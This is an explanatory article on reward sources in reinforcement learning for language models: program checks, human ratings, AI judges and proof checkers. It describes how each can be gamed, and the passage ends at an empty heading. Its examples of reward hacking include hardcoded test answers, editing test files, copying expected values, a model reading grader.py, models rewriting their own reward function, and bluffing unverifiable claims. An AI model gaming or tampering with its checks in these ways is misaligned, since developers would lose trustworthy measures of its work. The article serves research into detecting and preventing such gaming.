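# Reward sources for reinforcement learning of language models and how each can be gamed

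## How a reward trains a language model, and what it means to game one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward whatever earned a higher number. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. By then the model can produce fluent answers, but they aren't reliably correct or useful. Reinforcement learning pushes the model toward answers that score well.

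The reward source is whatever produces the score. It can be a program, a person, a second AI model that judges the output against written criteria, an instrument that measures some effect in the world, or a market that puts a price on the result. A score is rarely an exact measure of what the developers want, and a model trained heavily on an inexact score can end up scoring well while doing the task badly.

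The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score. It runs inside an environment, which includes the task, any tools and files, and the scoring code. The grader is the part of this setup that turns an episode into a number.

### The training loop

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes the method as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of several questions, adjusting the model toward the correct answers, and repeating with the same questions. Each adjustment changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each next token (a word or piece of a word). This makes the correct answers slightly more probable. The model also improves on questions that were not in the training set, which is why people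 use the method.

One of Lambert's examples is a request for a Python function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The grader runs the model's code on three tests: fib(0) should be 0, fib(1) should be 1 and fib(10) should be 55. The reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise. A reward that a fixed program computes in this way is called a verifiable reward. No such program exists to grade an explanation of opportunity cost, which has to be clear and helpful as well as accurate. For such requests, developers typically use a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer.

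In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) described human feedback, AI feedback and program-checked rewards in one mathematical framework. They found that the three differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in the algorithm that uses it.

A raw score of 1 carries little information by itself. On an easy problem nearly every attempt earns it, and on a hard one it may be a rare success worth learning from. So a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, set out the rule. The model makes G attempts, the grader gives them scores r₁ to r_G, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

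$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group average r̄, divided by the group's standard deviation s. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later paper from the company, describes a model called R1-Zero that was trained on about 5.3 million scored attempts. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Fixed programs rewarded the attempts based on whether the answer was right and whether the output followed the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

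Two mechanisms limit how much the model changes in response to high scores. The algorithm clips the credit it gives for any one change in an output's probability, and a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. For R1-Zero, the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty tied the policy to a recent version of itself more than to the original.

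### One honest pass and one cheat

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Fibonacci task. One is a correct function. Another is a fake that returns 0, 1 and 55 for the three inputs in the tests and wrong values for every other input. The other six fail the tests, so the grader returns two 1s and six 0s.

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54. Nothing else changes.)

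Training reinforces the correct function and the fake equally, because the formula takes eight numbers as input and the numbers for these two attempts are identical. The fake is a false positive, an output that the grader rewards although it fails the intended task. Repeated updates can make a rare false positive common.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives exactly what such an update does when every reward is 0 or 1. The update points from the average failing attempt toward the average passing attempt, and its strength is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the Fibonacci group, half of the passing attempts are honest solutions and half are fakes, so the update moves the model toward both.

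This gets worse on harder problems. If no attempt solves the problem honestly and the fake is the only pass among eight, the mean score falls to 0.125, the fake's advantage rises to about +2.65, and the update reinforces only the fake. If the model has learned the trick so well that all eight attempts use it, every score is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the group provides no training signal that would remove the trick. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the update shrinks toward zero when most attempts in a group get the same score, however many of them are wrong.

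Unanimous groups are common even without cheating. Bay and Yearick estimated from Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with known success rates, that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. A variant of the algorithm called DAPO discards unanimous groups. Another, called Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, which in the Fibonacci case would leave advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. Neither variant separates the honest function from the fake, because both use the same eight marks.

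Training can reinforce a cheat only after the model has produced it at least once. Lambert describes this kind of training as taking behaviors that work only occasionally in the starting model and making them robust. This is useful when the behavior is careful arithmetic, but training can reinforce a cheat like returning 55 just as well.

### The boat that never finished the race

Gaming of this sort is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the video game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect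 the informal goal.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, argues that the fault lay in the combination of reward and environment. Giving points for targets along a route is a reasonable way to encourage a player to follow it, but it fails when the targets reappear and the map contains a lagoon where the boat can circle and keep hitting them. The same reward would probably have produced a boat that raced if the layout had been slightly different, so inspecting the scoring rule alone would not have revealed the problem.

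### Gaming, tampering and reward-seeking

Three terms describe what can go wrong, and people often run them together.

Specification gaming is behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", according to *Specification gaming* (2020), a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues. One of their examples is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Many writers use "reward hacking" as a synonym, but some distinguish the two. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what a model learns to exploit during training, and studies "specification gaming" in models already in use.

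Krakovna and colleagues also point out that the same process can produce both gaming and ingenuity. An algorithm that searches widely for high reward will find the trick of flipping the block, and it will also find Go moves that no human expert expected. The difference is whether the task was specified correctly, and they concede that there is no objective test for that. A better algorithm can make gaming worse, since it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

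Dharna and colleagues distinguish gaming that exploits a flawed reward, which can be fixed by changing the reward, from gaming that exploits a bug or unstated rule in the environment, which can be fixed by changing the environment. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy. One of their cases, from the strategy game StarCraft II, involved both kinds. The designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to leave those units alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. After the designers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

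Reward tampering is a narrower problem, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines as inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces the reward. The agent may change the reward function itself or corrupt the information that the function receives. One of the paper's examples is a hypothetical agent that exploits a real bug in some versions of Super Mario. The bug lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, so a capable enough agent could use it to set its own score.

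Papers differ on whether tampering counts as gaming. Everitt and colleagues place it outside the "gaming" of a reward function, while Krakovna and colleagues list it among the problems that any solution to specification gaming has to cover. (Everitt is an author of both.) Under the second usage, which is more convenient, tampering is the kind of gaming that alters the grader, its inputs or its records. For example, a model that returns 0, 1 and 55 games the Fibonacci tests but leaves them intact, while a model that edits the test file so that every function passes is tampering.

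Reward-seeking, by contrast, concerns what a model's behavior depends on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses the term for how far a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. The study measures this by changing those beliefs and checking whether the model's behavior changes to match. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader will reward even ones. The model reasons about the grader, disregards the request and answers 4.

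Højmark and colleagues note that the boat was not reward-seeking. It had a habit that happened to earn reward, with no concept of a grader.

Gaming and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that has learned always to mark difficult tests as "skip", which is gaming but requires no thought about rewards. A reward-seeking model can behave impeccably as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior, and its outputs under those conditions will not distinguish it from a model that does not seek reward. The line is not perfectly sharp, since a model can have a vague or partial picture of how its developers grade it.

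### What changes when the model is an agent

In the Fibonacci example, the model writes one answer and stops. Developers increasingly train models as agents, which act over many steps. *SENTINEL* (2026) lists web search, browser and device control, software engineering, online shopping and conversations with simulated users among the applications. In a typical episode, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, the model produces an output such as a command, and the environment returns an observation such as the contents of a file. The two alternate until the model finishes and receives a single reward.

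That single reward then applies to everything the agent did. Under the rule in *DeepSeekMath*, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRACE* that an episode may contain dozens of tool calls, and that a failed episode may include many useful steps before the fatal mistake. Training on the outcome alone penalizes those useful steps as much as the mistake. Conversely, if an agent reads the code carefully, makes an honest start, then opens the test file, copies out the expected values and passes, the copying earns the same positive advantage as the careful reading.

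Tao and colleagues address this by giving each tool call its own credit, based on how much it raises the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to the known correct answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long web searches, this raised a small model's score from 7.2 to 35.6. The method was designed to speed up learning, not to stop cheating. A tool call that opened a leaked answer key would presumably receive high credit, because having the answer in view would greatly raise the probability the frozen model assigns to it.

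The other change is that the agent may be able to affect its own grading. The boat could not edit its score, but an agent with a command line may be working on the same machine as the tests. Krakovna and colleagues remark that designers commonly assume the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which an intermediate version of OpenAI's o3 model, from before any safety training, found a file called grader.py in its workspace. The model added an irrelevant piece of text-handling code to its answer because the file checked for it. They chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In the terms above, this is gaming and reward-seeking but not tampering, because the model read the grader and did not change it.

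In experiments, language models have taken the further step of rewriting their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study in which models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks did this less than 1% of the time, though nobody had trained them to. The review cautions that such a deliberately arranged series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

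### The five sources

The table sets out where the score can come from. A rubric, in the third row, is a written list of criteria.

| Reward source | Who or what scores | On what evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | A fixed program: an answer match, a test suite or a proof checker | The final answer, the behavior of the code, or the proof | Usually seconds or minutes after the attempt |
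| Human judgement | People, or a reward model trained on their comparisons | The output as a reader or user experiences it | Hours or days for people; almost at once for a reward model |
| AI judge | A language model, usually applying a rubric | The output, and sometimes the record of steps behind it | Almost at once |
| Measurement of the world | An instrument, sensor or activity log | What happened after the model acted | When the effect appears, which may take seconds or years |
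| Market | Traders, buyers or the settlement of a bet | Prices, profits, sales or forecast outcomes | When the trade closes, the product sells or the event resolves |

Developers often mix these reward sources within one training run. The final round of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* used program checks for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests, with a bonus for reasoning in a single language. The categories can also overlap. DeepSeek intended its reward model for helpfulness to capture human preferences, but trained it on 66,000 comparisons made by another of the company's language models. That model judged each pair four times, with the two answers in random order.

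## Results a program can check: tests, answers and proofs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on scores from fixed programs because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, it had seen that neural reward models "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Retraining those models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. The finished R1 model's last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based reward only in the final 400 because it had found that more steps with it may lead to reward hacking.

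The main argument for verifiable rewards is that they avoid the errors of a reward model. A policy trained for long enough against a reward model may find outputs that the reward model scores too highly. When a program only checks whether the final answer is 77, flattery, a confident tone and a long explanation cannot raise the score.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, describes rewards that a program can check as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the textbook, says that most setups for mathematics and code don't use a reward model "because the models are robust to over-optimization in these domains". Over-optimization is training against a score for so long that the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published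 in December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called rewards of this kind "objective (non-gameable)". He said that they allow much longer training than earlier methods did, and he credited this longer training with most of that year's progress in capabilities.

Dash and colleagues make the weaker claim that the policy can't directly manipulate the check, which is true as long as the policy has no access to the scoring code. "Non-gameable" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the policy can't score well without doing the task. That is false whenever the program doesn't check everything the designers care about, which is common.

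### How the programs compute a score

The simplest check compares answers. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model works its way to 77 and puts the number in a marked box. A short program extracts whatever is in the box, and the reward is 1 if it equals the stored answer. Dash and colleagues write the rule as

$$R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*]$$

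where y is the model's answer and y* is the reference answer. The result is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. The comparison can allow for differences of format, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.

Unit tests run the model's code instead. The Fibonacci task gave a reward only if all three tests passed, while some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Partial credit gives the model more to learn from on hard tasks, but the weighting is arbitrary. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if one feature has a single hard test and another has a hundred trivial ones, the pass rate mostly reflects the trivial tests. Its method merges tests that reject the same attempts and gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass.

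Training tasks based on real software usually start from a bug that someone has already fixed. The model sees the code and the bug report and writes a patch (a change to the code). It earns the reward if the patch passes hidden tests taken from the original fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, note that people who build collections of these tasks check only that the original fix passes the tests and the unfixed code fails them. This check shows that a patch can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch will earn it or that every incorrect patch will fail.

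A proof checker works on mathematics written in a formal language. In Lean, the formal language most widely used in this research, a theorem is a precise statement and a proof is an object that has to match it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a one-line example that assumes a equals b and uses the symmetry of equality to prove that b equals a. A trusted core program called the kernel checks the proof, and the model earns the reward if the kernel accepts it.

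### Tests that cover too little

The fake Fibonacci function exploited the small number of inputs tested, but wrong code often gets through real test suites without any trick.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens in SWE-Gym, a collection of about 2,400 bug-fixing tasks for training coding agents. They gathered 1,854 distinct patches that a 9-billion-parameter model had written and that passed the hidden tests. They counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both judged it incorrect and a script showed that it changed some behavior the original fix had left alone. By this deliberately strict rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong, and another 37.3% remained undetermined. One of the wrong patches, to the data-analysis library pandas, ignored one of a function's arguments.

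The true share of wrong patches could be higher, because the rule misses fixes that are merely incomplete. It could also be lower. Two of the researchers reviewed, without seeing the verdicts, 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and one judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12.

The opposite error was even more common. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks whose individual tests the audit judged, at least one test rejected correct fixes, for example because it called a private method that the bug report never mentioned. If such a test rejects every reasonable patch, all the attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If it rejects only some, training favors patches that happen to match a detail the model could not have inferred. In the original training set, tasks of this second kind supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts that changed the model. Replacing or repairing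 the flawed tasks raised the trained model's scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, two standard tests of bug fixing.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the tests that let wrong patches through by writing 493 new ones, which caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. When they trained the model again with the new tests, its training reward fell by 13 points on the affected tasks, but its scores on other tasks did not detectably change.

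*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), by a different Zhang, found much the same with smaller models and simpler problems. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model twice on the same 250 short Python tasks, once with rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and once with rewards from a different set of about 105 generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Nearly half of the passes that the larger set would have rejected were wrong code, and the rest were not clear bugs. Yet on new problems, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher, with a likely upper limit of 0.75.

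The model was probably not learning to exploit the weak tests, and training was just rewarding errors it would have made anyway. The share of wrong code among its rewarded answers did not grow after the first training steps, and the untrained model made the same mistakes. This is reassuring for models of this size over 400 steps, but the share might still grow for a more capable model in a longer run.

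One fix is to write more tests, but new tests introduce errors of their own. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated suites that removed many false positives with almost no downside, and others that made most correct programs time out or tested inputs outside the specification. In the *SWE-ABS* (2026) method, a language model writes new tests and then removes requirements specific to the original fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. The method then adds tests for relevant code that the new ones still don't run. The check used to reward a model for writing tests can also be flawed. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that its check sometimes accepted tests with gaps in them.

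### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answer matching checks even less of the work than a test suite does, because it compares only the final answer with the reference. A model that simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and is rewarded despite the invalid method.

That example comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on final answers alone and then had people read its solutions. In some, the model tested a rule on a few cases and declared it true for all. In others, it made an error that didn't affect the final answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asked for the absolute value. The strangest solutions contained what they call miracle steps, where a confused derivation suddenly reaches the right answer without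 justification.

Correct answers with unsound reasoning were not rare. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model found a correct final answer for 57.9% of the problems, but a correct answer backed by sound reasoning for only 26.7%.

Memorization probably explains many of the miracle steps. When the model had to answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems where its reasoning was faulty in other ways. The model may have seen some of the answers before and jumped to them when its derivation failed, and answer matching rewards that as much as a real solution.

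Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the developers wanted. If they need only the final answer, the shortcut does no harm on problems where it works, but the reward reinforces the wrong behavior if they want a model that reasons reliably on new problems. Mang and colleagues reduced miracle steps by 71% by scoring the whole solution against written criteria, but their method relies on an AI judge, which verifiable rewards were supposed to avoid.

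### Guessing when "I don't know" earns nothing

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing some fact correctly. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the general claim that under right-or-wrong scoring that gives nothing for abstaining, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

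If a GRPO group of eight attempts contains one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three admissions of ignorance, the lucky guess gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. Training therefore discourages the honest admissions as much as the wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If a wrong answer costs λ points, the 10% guess earns 0.1 − 0.9λ on average, which is negative once λ is above 1/9, or about 0.11. That would still leave a 20% guess profitable. To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence t, the penalty has to be

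$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which gives 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, which does not fit its own formula.)

Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss benchmarks. Nine of the ten they reviewed used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions, so that the model can decide whether to answer. The arithmetic is the same when the score is a training reward.

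Rewarding abstention changes what models do. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter model full marks for either answering correctly or explicitly admitting uncertainty. The model could have earned full marks by never answering, but it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a moderate reward for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

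### Paying for a claim that nobody can check

Guessing is one case of a wider problem, in which a reward function rewards one kind of answer but can't verify it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when this teaches a model to bluff.

Their motivating example is a model that has to say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer BUGGY and supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm that. It can also answer CORRECT, which no set of tests can fully confirm. The reward pays b for CORRECT with no check, r for BUGGY with a working counterexample, and nothing for BUGGY with a failed one. On a buggy program, then, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples, so it pays better on average when

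$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

Before reinforcement learning, one of the models found a working counterexample 73.5% of the time. If the reward is b = 1 for a bluff and r = 1.2 for a working counterexample, an attempt to find one has an average reward of about 0.88, so bluffing is the better choice. Raising r to 1.5 increases that average to about 1.10, which makes the honest attempt better.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, school mathematics and, mainly, logic puzzles in which the model must say whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The puzzles have exact checks for both answers, but they deliberately rewarded an unproved "yes" so that it would play the role of CORRECT. They measured honesty as the share of cases in which the model gave the honest verdict when the bluff was available. They counted a run as surviving if this share was at least 60% at the end, and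 as collapsed if it was 20% or less.

Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started above the threshold ended in collapse. For runs that started below it, the outcome depended on whether the model improved before bluffing replaced honest attempts. Training under the check makes honest attempts succeed more often, which can raise pr/b past 1. When pr/b started at 0.95 on the easier puzzles, the share of honest attempts in all four runs first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87.

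To confirm that the check was responsible, the researchers ran a control called the lottery. It rewarded honest attempts at random, whether or not they were valid, so the model could not increase its reward by improving them. The average reward at the start was the same as with the real check. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with a real check survived and two more ended in between.

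The simple rule also leaves something out. Many programs really are correct, and training on those pushes the model toward saying CORRECT everywhere. The paper's fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where p̃ is the success rate weighted toward the cases on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the cases where CORRECT is right. This pull is strong early on and fades as the model settles those cases, so runs just above the basic threshold become less honest before they recover. On code, runs at pr/b = 1.25 fell nearly to zero and were still climbing when training ended.

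Rewarding honest attempts much more causes the opposite problem. At pr/b = 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%. On the harder puzzles, it worked better to reward only checked answers at first and cut the payoff once the model had improved. Three runs trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the lower payoff. The same model trained at that payoff from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest before partly recovering.

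The mathematics experiment shows how the same arithmetic can make a penalty for guessing backfire. The safe option there is to say "I don't know". The model could solve about 70% of the problems, so answering and abstaining break even at a penalty of p/(1 − p), or about 2.3, where p is the chance of being right. Going by the ratios in the paper, a run with a penalty of about 3 kept answering, while two runs with a penalty of about 9 ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. In theory, a model facing a penalty of 9 should still answer any problem it is more than 90% sure of, and there were presumably some such problems, but training in these runs taught the model to abstain on almost every problem.

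The study also offers some evidence that the model still had information about which puzzle cases were true after its answers collapsed. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations before training could still largely separate true cases from false ones after training, even though the model now gave the same answer to both. These results all come from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters trained for at most 200 steps, and many rest on a single run. The threshold is worth calculating before training, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for large models.

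### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Proof checkers are the strongest case for verifiable rewards. A proof can cover every input, while tests try only some. If the Fibonacci task had required a Lean proof that the function returns the right value for every n, the fake that returned 0, 1 and 55 could not have passed. The checker also rejects invalid reasoning even when the conclusion is correct, which rules out miracle steps.

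What the kernel certifies is that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that it cannot tell whether the statement is the one that people meant. They ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 cases where a machine-checkable certificate showed that the statement was unprovable or empty. (Some of these are duplicates, because the variants overlap.)

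Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A formula that looks right to a mathematician can therefore mean something else in Lean. Other faults are translation errors. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the formal version left out the equality cases.

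The effect on training depends on how the statement is wrong. A false statement has no proof, so the model wastes its attempts and earns no reward. A weakened statement gives the full reward for an easier problem. Vacuous statements, whose assumptions contradict each other, are the worst kind for a reward. Anything follows from a contradiction, so "if n is below 3 and above 5, then n is prime" has a valid proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in a problem about repeating patterns. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of the pattern, but did not exclude zero, which always counts as a period. A model could prove the theorem by pointing out the contradiction, without doing any of the intended mathematics.

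This matters more when AI models write the formal statements too. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems, lists eleven suspicious patterns to look for in such statements. For example, a model may replace a condition with "True", or claim that an object exists without describing it. Lean accepts most of these patterns without warning, so a developer who rewarded a model just for producing statements that Lean accepts would reward them too.

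Automatic checks can catch some vacuous statements. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. The researchers built this check after an AI-written statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals turned out to have contradictory assumptions, even though its translation back into ordinary language had passed as faithful. They acknowledge that none of their checks is perfect.

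The surrounding software also needs attention. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean, since fixed, that let at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear accepted without ordinary kernel verification. A problem file can also contain an axiom that assumes what the model is supposed to prove, and some proof commands rely on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. The researchers recommend that graders use patched versions and check which axioms each proof uses.

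Someone still needs to read the statement. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of statistical learning theory, an AI agent reviewed three wrong statements several times without catching the errors. It kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples and found that the statements were wrong. *AI4SLT* recommends that a person review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it. That is practical for a single theorem but harder for FormalMath, the largest collection that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited, which has 5,560 problems.

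## Human judgement: ratings, comparisons and user reactions

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no formal statement for a proof checker to verify. Someone who reads two explanations of opportunity cost can usually say which is clearer, but could not write a program to make that judgement. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a way to use human preferences where an explicit reward function is hard to write.

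People can also catch gaming that a fixed program misses, because they can object to things nobody thought to test for. Anyone watching the CoastRunners boat circling a lagoon would have seen that it wasn't racing, and a programmer who read the fake Fibonacci function would have rejected it. If the aim is a model that people find useful, their approval measures that more directly than any pass rate.

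Lambert and colleagues point out that the method assumes that all preferences can be measured and that a higher score means better behavior. The underlying theory also requires a reward function to return the same value whenever the same situation comes up, but people's preferences change over time.

### From comparisons to a reward

A rater typically sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to give every answer a score that would explain such choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard version, called the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ on prompt x depends only on the difference between the two scores:

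$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point means 73% and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where the rater chose y_w over y_l. If the reward model puts the chosen answer 1 point ahead, this loss is 0.31. If it puts the chosen answer 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31. Only differences count, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

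The reward model then stands in for the raters while the policy trains. Shapira and colleagues give the KL penalty a weight of 1/β, so a larger β means harder optimization. If the starting model is π_base, the ideal result is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Suppose the starting model gives one of two answers to a prompt, each half the time, and raters prefer the first answer 60% of the time. The reward gap is then the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The trained policy gives the first answer 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. A high β therefore turns a mild preference among raters into nearly uniform behavior, which is useful when the majority is right but happens equally when it is wrong.

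### Paid raters and live users

The raters may be crowdworkers, experts who follow written guidelines, or users of a finished product. Guidelines give the developer some control over what raters reward, but they can reflect researchers' priorities more than users'. Users judge answers to their own problems, and their feedback costs the developer nothing, but a thumbs-up, a heart, or an edit that someone keeps conveys little information.

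Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can adapt its tricks to individual users, because they reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. It generally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so with raters it can learn only tricks that work on average.

Users also grade answers to their own questions, and someone with a mistaken belief may mark down an answer that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will favor agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but have not tested this.

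The simplest live signal is whether someone accepts a suggestion. The coding tool Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept the prediction with a keystroke. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

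$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This is the same arithmetic as a penalty for wrong answers, with silence in place of "I don't know".

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Flattery is unlikely to explain the higher acceptance rate, because users know what they were about to type and the suggestions are usually short enough to check.

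### When the reward model misreads people

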